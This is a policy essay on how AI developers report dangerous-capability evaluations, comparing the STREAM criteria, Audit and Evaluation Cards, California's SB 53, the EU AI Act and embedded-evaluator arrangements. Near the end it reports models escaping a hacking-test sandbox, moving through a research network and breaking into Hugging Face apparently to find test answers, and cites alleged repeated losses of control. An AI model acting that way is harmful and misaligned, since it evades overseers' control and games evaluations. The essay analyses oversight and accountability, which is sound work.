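Some developers compare a new model with their previous ones. McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model may look only slightly more capable than the last, even as the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

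For each criterion a developer earns one point, half a point or nothing. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report without full marks doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise it independently. This seems too strict, because outsiders can judge the current model without a forecast about the developer's next one, although they do need the threshold.

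### A vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose that a model report contains the sentence "On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored above human experts." A reader can't tell from this:

- what an attacker could do with such a model, or what score would have led the developer to add safeguards;
- how many questions there were, what form the answers took and who marked them;
- which version of the model took the test, with what tools, and whether it refused any questions;
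- how far the model was ahead, and whether the gap could be chance;
- how many experts took part, in which fields, and whether they answered the same questions under the same conditions;
- what the developer decided as a result.

Here is a version that would meet most of the criteria. All its numbers and details are invented.

> This test measures whether the model can give someone with a science degree laboratory advice that normally takes a doctorate to give. We are concerned about a small group of such people trying to produce a known virus. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 40%, the average for 20 science undergraduates, would rule this ability out, and that a higher score would lead us to add safeguards. We used all 120 short-answer questions in the test. A typical question describes a cell culture that has stopped growing and asks for the most likely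 cause. Two microbiologists wrote the answer key and a third checked it. An AI grader marked the answers and agreed with a microbiologist on 93% of a random sample of 200. We tested a copy of the release version that we had trained not to refuse, with web search and up to 30 minutes per question. It averaged 56% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 47% to 65%). Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 48% (39% to 57%). Each answered 30 questions from their own field in four hours, with the internet but without AI. We could not rule the ability out, so we added the safeguards. Our safety team had twelve days to study the results. One of its seven members thought the test was too easy to support any conclusion.

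The original sentence was true, but the result looks much less impressive in the fuller version. With intervals this wide, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The virologists also had an advantage because they answered only questions from their own field, while the model had to answer them all. The decision depended on the 40% mark, which the original sentence left out, rather than on the comparison with experts.

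The rewrite is a little over 200 words long, and nothing in it would help anyone make a weapon. When McCaslin and colleagues drafted their own model answers, they likewise found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM was published, so the grades reflect what developers did of their own accord. These reports were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to grade.

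Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. No report printed an example question, fully described the elicitation or specified what results would have changed its conclusion.

Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest, because each company did well on different ones. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

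All three graders had helped to write STREAM, so another team might have graded differently. As precautions, two of them graded most of the tests separately, the group settled the differences, and they invited each company to object before finalising the grades.

Their examples show how an omission can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They point out that this comparison is not quite fair either, because the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

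That test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's scores on it were also hard to interpret from the test's name alone. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that makes the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI was hardly concealing anything.

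Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" but gave no example question. Outsiders couldn't tell whether answering them required facts that anyone could look up or detailed plans. The number of questions does let readers estimate how precise a score is. With 33 questions, a model that scores 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 77%, so a threshold in that range would be hard to apply.

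### Tests of 2026 models

By spring 2026, at least one leading model had scored above human experts on a series of biology tests. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio staff had helped to write STREAM, and their own report is a useful case for applying its criteria. The assessment that follows is informal.

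SecureBio reports the test's construction and performance well. It gives the number of questions (322), what they cover and what they leave out, and it ran the test at least ten times. It gives a margin of error of 0.3 points, which probably reflects only how much the score varied between runs. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all the virology questions SecureBio might have asked, the 95% interval is about five points either side of the score.

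SecureBio often gave experts only some of the questions, so the human comparison is weaker than "higher than every expert" suggests. On a separate test of very rare knowledge, one expert beat the model but had answered only two questions.

Refusals make elicitation hard to judge. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks biological content, but the model could still decline to answer. It refused so often on one set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. Sometimes it said it was refusing and then gave much of the answer anyway. SecureBio also gives scores that leave out refused questions. By this measure, the older Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on a test about especially dangerous pathogens, but it answered less than a tenth of the questions, and those may well have been the least sensitive ones.

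SecureBio does not set a score at which OpenAI should have added safeguards. Setting one is perhaps not an outside tester's job, but without one, readers can't connect the 52% with the decision to release.

Once models outscore the experts, comparing their scores no longer helps a developer tell one model from the next. STREAM then allows the developer to drop the comparison if it explains why and offers an alternative. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's chemical and biological risk finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It now mainly assesses whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The newest automated test for this higher threshold that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced in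 May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Comparisons with earlier models remain common. The safety evaluation summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins with the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released. That may be sound, but a reader who wants the evidence has to go back to the report on the older model. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also refers readers to a separate risk report for part of the company's reasoning. STREAM's single-document rule is meant to prevent this kind of search.

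OpenAI has improved how it reports changes since the launch of Astra, when it altered scores on its announcement page without saying so. Astra's system card includes a dated list of changes (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, OpenAI noted there that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test how the model behaves rather than what it knows, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

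### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM contains little about the relationship between a developer and the people who test its model. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus on it in *Audit Cards*. They want each report to identify the testers and state what access they had, how the developer chose them, who paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also want the testers to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

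Researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on several points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the testers had examined (1.25), and lowest for access (0.35) and how the developer had chosen and paid the testers (0.15). Only three reports described the testers' backgrounds. A report could meet every STREAM criterion without disclosing a conflict of interest.

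STREAM and Audit Cards both depend on somebody filling in a form. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) doubt that many developers will, and built software that gathers results from existing databases and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results, most of them unrelated to weapons. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold about half the time.

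The software can miss details that a developer published in a long PDF but nobody entered in a database, so the true gaps may be smaller than they appear. It also can't assess whether a test is good or whether its result justified a release. Evaluation Cards are therefore best for finding patterns across thousands of results, while STREAM is much more useful for deciding whether to believe a single biological test.

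### Details too dangerous to print

Developers have a good reason to withhold some information about these tests. A few hundred questions about failed virology experiments, together with their correct answers, could teach a reader a good deal about techniques that people usually learn from colleagues in a laboratory. A developer with bad intentions could also use the set to train a model. SecureBio leaves overtly hazardous material out of the Virology Capabilities Test, but it deliberately includes methods that someone could misuse, and it restricts access to the questions. SecureBio says in its rules for model assessment that it gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

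Publishing results can be hazardous too. If someone publishes that a model is unusually good at a dangerous task and has weak safeguards, attackers learn which model to use. Biosecurity specialists also worry about attention hazards, where publicity alerts people to a method they might not have considered.

McCaslin and colleagues propose two ways to handle sensitive details. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of an example. Their imaginary test question hides the pathogen's name and the property to be changed, but still shows that the model has to produce a detailed laboratory procedure. Alternatively, the developer can leave a detail out without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The developer decides what counts as sensitive, which can include proprietary methods as well as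 dangerous ones, so the arrangement depends on how much access the outside body has and how free it is to disagree.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a more cautious position. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts information into three tiers: what developers can tell the public, what they should share only with trusted networks of governments, researchers and other developers, and what they should keep almost entirely private. A detail moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm.

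| Detail | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Public, with redactions if needed | Public, with redactions if needed |
| Model's score | Public | Public in general |
| Human baseline | Public | Public |
| Score that would show a dangerous ability | Public | Not listed |
| Elicitation methods | Public, except for sensitive parts that an outside body has seen | Trusted networks, with perhaps the hours spent and general approach made public |
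| Reasoning from result to risk | Public | Overall risk level public, detailed interpretation for trusted networks |
| Specific weakness in a model's safeguards | Withheld if an outside body has seen it | Private, at least until fixed |

Those who want fuller reports can reply that publishing baselines, sample sizes and thresholds creates almost no risk. Knowing that a test has 120 questions or that twelve virologists averaged 48% does not help anyone grow a virus. The Forum agrees that human baselines are unlikely to add to the risk. It gives no reason for hiding thresholds, and it is hard to think of a good one. So fear of misuse explains very little of what Reed and colleagues found missing. A month before the first of the three reports came out, the Forum had recommended publishing one redacted example question per benchmark. It had also suggested, in its *Early Best Practices for Frontier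 AI Safety Evaluations*, that developers show some prompts and hide the rest. Yet Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all founding members of the Forum, printed no example questions in the three reports.

Elicitation is a harder case because a precise account of how testers drew dangerous knowledge out of a model could help someone else do the same. But readers need that account more than almost anything else, since the set-up alone can change a score greatly, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The Forum admits that its experts disagreed, and that many wanted developers to publish these methods. STREAM's compromise seems right, with developers publishing the general approach and the resources spent, and an outside body confirming that the rest of the elicitation was thorough.

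The Forum also reports that some experts think the amount of disclosure should depend on the result. A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability should show more of its evidence, because others need to check the claim and there is less to hide. A developer whose model has crossed a threshold might publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but the public would learn less as models became more dangerous. It also doesn't excuse developers from explaining themselves once they have crossed the first threshold. When Anthropic accepts that a model can help people with basic training and releases it on the ground that it can't yet replace experts, it is making a new claim about what the model cannot do. By this reasoning, outsiders should see more of the evidence for that claim.

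## California's duty to publish and the European Union's confidential reports

Developers published their 2025 chemical and biological test results voluntarily. California has since made some publication compulsory, so anyone can read a short account of a test on the day a model comes out, though they have few ways to check it. The European Union requires developers to send a much fuller report to a regulator, which can check a good deal but keeps the report confidential, so the public may never learn what the regulator found.

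### The Seoul commitments and three releases in 2025

Sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and what the company would do to stay below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

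The commitments did not require a report with each new model or set a deadline for publishing one. Three releases in 2025 showed how much discretion this gave companies.

- Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March and published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would come with general availability.
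- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

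OpenAI's defence is the best of the three. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than models the company had already assessed, a separate report would have added little. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a frontier model. Google's defence is weaker, because people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro and labelling it "experimental" did not make it safer. Grok 4 was xAI's most capable model, and for six weeks the only public evidence that anyone had tested it was a statement from an adviser.

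### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls the new approach "very light-touch". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes that SB 53 lacks the earlier bill's section on third-party audits. Illinois has since passed its own law on such audits.

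The statute, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), deals only with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

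A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, how it reviews test results before a release, and its use of third parties to assess risk. The statute sets no threshold itself and does not require outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. So a developer could apparently relax a threshold,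 release a model under it, and explain the change up to 30 days later.

The second document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as this report. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. A large developer must add summaries of:

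1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
2. the results;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
4. the other steps it took to follow the framework.

If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, xAI would have owed a report on the day it released Grok 4, provided it had used enough computing power to train the model. Google could not have relied on the word "experimental", because the only relevant exception is for giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would have depended on a definite figure, the amount of computing power used to train it. However, outsiders usually don't know that figure, and the statute does not require developers to publish it.

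SB 53's requirement to summarise is much weaker than the STREAM standard for reporting biological tests. SB 53 does not require developers to state the number of test items, the harness, the elicitation or the margin of error, though it encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The rule is sensible but leaves a large gap, because it applies only to information removed from a document, and the document need only contain summaries. A developer that never mentions the harness has redacted nothing, so it does not have to explain the omission.

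A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers the percentage is far smaller. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers.

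### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In early February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them.

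OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

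The Midas Project disputed both parts of this answer. It argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy when a less advanced predecessor had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

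Whichever reading is right, a developer should not settle what its threshold means in the same document that announces that a model has satisfied it, because readers cannot then tell whether OpenAI had always understood the rule this way or adopted the reading when it needed one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification. It did if the statement in the system card materially changed the framework, but not if the statement only explained what the framework already meant. SB 53 protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that protection does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

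Publication was useful in this dispute because the Midas Project could quote OpenAI's rule back to the company. But a published standard also needs someone to rule on its meaning. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuits

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after breaking out of a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

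SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED concludes that OpenAI did not have to report this one because nobody was killed or injured, there was no catastrophic harm and the law excludes safety tests. That is probably right, but the statute is slightly less clear than this suggests. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is injured, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only in tests designed to bring it out, and OpenAI was testing hacking. A lawyer could argue that the attack qualified as an incident, but would first have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI rather than simply exploited a flaw.

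Even a report to the state would not have informed the public directly. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. So are the summaries that large developers send the Office, by default every three months, about risks from using their models internally. From January 2027 the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Bonta is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.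 The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

The alleged conduct is close to what SB 53 penalises, and the complaint also shows how hard it can be to get information from a developer. Bonta had served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

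OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the claims, and the figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of cases of lost control, not of cyberattacks. But if Bonta's account is even roughly accurate, a state with the power to compel answers still could not establish what had happened in the company's tests. Journalists and researchers, who lack that power, are in a much worse position to find out.

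Four advocacy groups had filed their own suit a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library. The groups could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek.

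### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model of published frameworks and reports. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office pointed out several differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish an annual report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

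The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further by making developers record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Such records would have served accountability better than a shorter reporting deadline, because a regulator could have rerun a disputed test. The governor's amendments replaced most of that version with wording close to California's.

Congress could override both state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI.

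### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act covers more models than SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act has no revenue threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

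The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office its full safety framework, and a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The developer may not redact the Model Report unless national security law requires it. If it has good reason for delay, it can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 business days. The Model Report has to contain much that SB 53 leaves out:

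- a justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the results of its tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one;
- reports from any outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality and security allow.

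The random samples are a particularly good idea because a developer cannot pick its best examples. Five would often be enough to reveal a badly flawed test. If 42% of the items were faulty, as in the original FrontierMath, the chance that five random ones were all sound would be about 7%. The AI Office would still need staff who could recognise a fault, and an input and an output do not show whether the official answer is right.

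The public gets much less. The AI Act does not require developers to publish their safety evaluations. Under the Code, they publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. If a model meets the Code's criteria for being as safe as one already on the market, its developer does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

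Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, and fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

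### One test result under both laws

Suppose a large developer tests a new model on 100 tasks that involve breaking into computer networks. Under the developer's framework, a score of 60% triggers extra safeguards. The model scores 45% with a basic harness and 70% with better tools. The developer decides that the 45% result is more realistic and releases the model in California and Europe on the same day without the extra safeguards.

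| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A summary of the assessment and result, at release | A summary if the Code requires one |
| What the government sees | The same summary | The unredacted Model Report, normally by release |
| Who can act | The Attorney General, in court | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

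In California, the system card might say that the model "remained below our threshold for cyber risk". Anyone can read this and compare it with the framework, but a reader who doesn't know about the 70% result has no reason to doubt it. If the developer ran both tests as part of its assessment, leaving one out could well make the statement misleading. The Attorney General could then sue, but someone would have to tell him about the omission first. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, so a worried member of the safety team may be the most likely source.

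In Europe the Model Report should describe both runs and explain why the developer preferred the lower score. The AI Office could reject the explanation, order more information or have experts repeat the test with the better tools. A dishonest developer could still leave out the second run, though at greater financial risk than in California. The weakness is that if the AI Office accepted a poor explanation, nobody outside could criticise the decision, because they wouldn't know there had been anything to explain.

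The two laws partly compensate for each other because the same company has to satisfy both. The AI Office can compare the public statement in California with the confidential report and notice that the 70% is missing. But EU law requires the office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and Bonta has no general right to see what it holds. The EU could narrow this gap without revealing dangerous details by having the AI Office publish a short opinion on each Model Report, saying which tests it examined and whether it agrees with the conclusion.

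### How much companies publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness among AI companies. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover training data, computing power, risks, and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

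The two averages measure somewhat different things, because the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop does not mean that every company became more secretive. The index is too broad to show whether safety tests are well reported, because a company can gain many points by describing its training data. It is better evidence that voluntary openness varies widely, since companies scored from 14 to 95 on the same questions.

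Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 of the frameworks that SB 53 now makes binding. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The grades are harsh partly because of the standard chosen. Nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the lead author of the risk management framework behind the criteria. The graders acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

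A second calculation partly addresses this criticism. It takes the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these scores would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% and the combined best practices came to 75%. So most companies could improve a great deal by copying commitments that competitors have already made.

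The most important finding for accountability is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development, or would take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to companies' internal work on risk than to outside scrutiny.

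This is a serious problem for SB 53 because the law mostly holds a developer to its own rules. The Attorney General can check whether a company kept a commitment to pause when a model scores 60% on a named test, but almost any conduct complies with a framework under which the company may consider a pause. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, similarly told Nolan that the law's minimum is to adopt a plan of one's choice and be honest about it.

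### Whether legal duties make reports worse

Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that it produces documents that say little. A company that volunteers information can be frank, but when any sentence can lead to a penalty, its lawyers will remove whatever they can. They will also prefer vague statements, which are hard to prove false. SB 53 penalises both misleading statements and broken promises, so it gives developers two reasons to write this way. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure honest engineers, but it may not be enough for cautious lawyers.

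The reports published since January 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the safeguards apply only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the kind of statement the critics predict. The gaps in the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Astra also fit the prediction, although the gap in Astra's card concerned hallucination, which SB 53 probably does not cover.

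But reports lacked detail before they were required. Reed and colleagues found this in three reports from 2025, and GPT-4.1 had no system card. At least one change since then has been an improvement, as OpenAI now lists its corrections to Astra's card. A few examples cannot show whether the law made reports better or worse. A better test would be to grade the 2026 reports with STREAM and compare them with the three from 2025.

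Damage may be more likely in the frameworks, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. KQED cites the AI Safety Index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Legal liability could be one reason, but competition is at least as plausible, and Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments before SB 53 took effect.

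The remedy for thin reports is for the law to list what they must contain: the number of test items, the harness, the score and the threshold. If the law asks only for a "summary", a lawyer can shorten it almost indefinitely. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Adding a list of required test details would therefore probably take a new bill.

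## Outside evaluators and what they may publish

SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Such an evaluator might find a test run that a system card left out. Whether the public hears about it depends on what the evaluator may publish.

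### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. While the details were being worked out, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. This was awkward for Anthropic because its own June policy proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

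Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons for showing evaluators more than it shows the public. The evaluators are supposed to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public instead.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts of the text and they can publicly dispute the redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk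 report, is still in the first. The term "independent evaluator" therefore includes some organizations that need the company's approval to publish and others that don't.

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Their terms with OpenAI differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

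| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything it withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Any further material the evaluator asks for |
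| What the company can do to the report | Require narrowly defined redactions | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence | Request redactions of non-public information, and bar results on internal-only models |
| How the evaluator can respond | Question the redactions publicly | Explain how they affect its conclusions | State whether they affected its conclusions |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only on released models. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, but have no way to test an internal one. This restriction therefore deserves more attention than the redactions, because it withholds the findings that the public is least able to get elsewhere. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board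 will receive the full version of the findings.

The other restriction is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is partly reasonable, since casual remarks can be wrong. But OpenAI may be least willing to confirm the remarks most worth publishing. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something.

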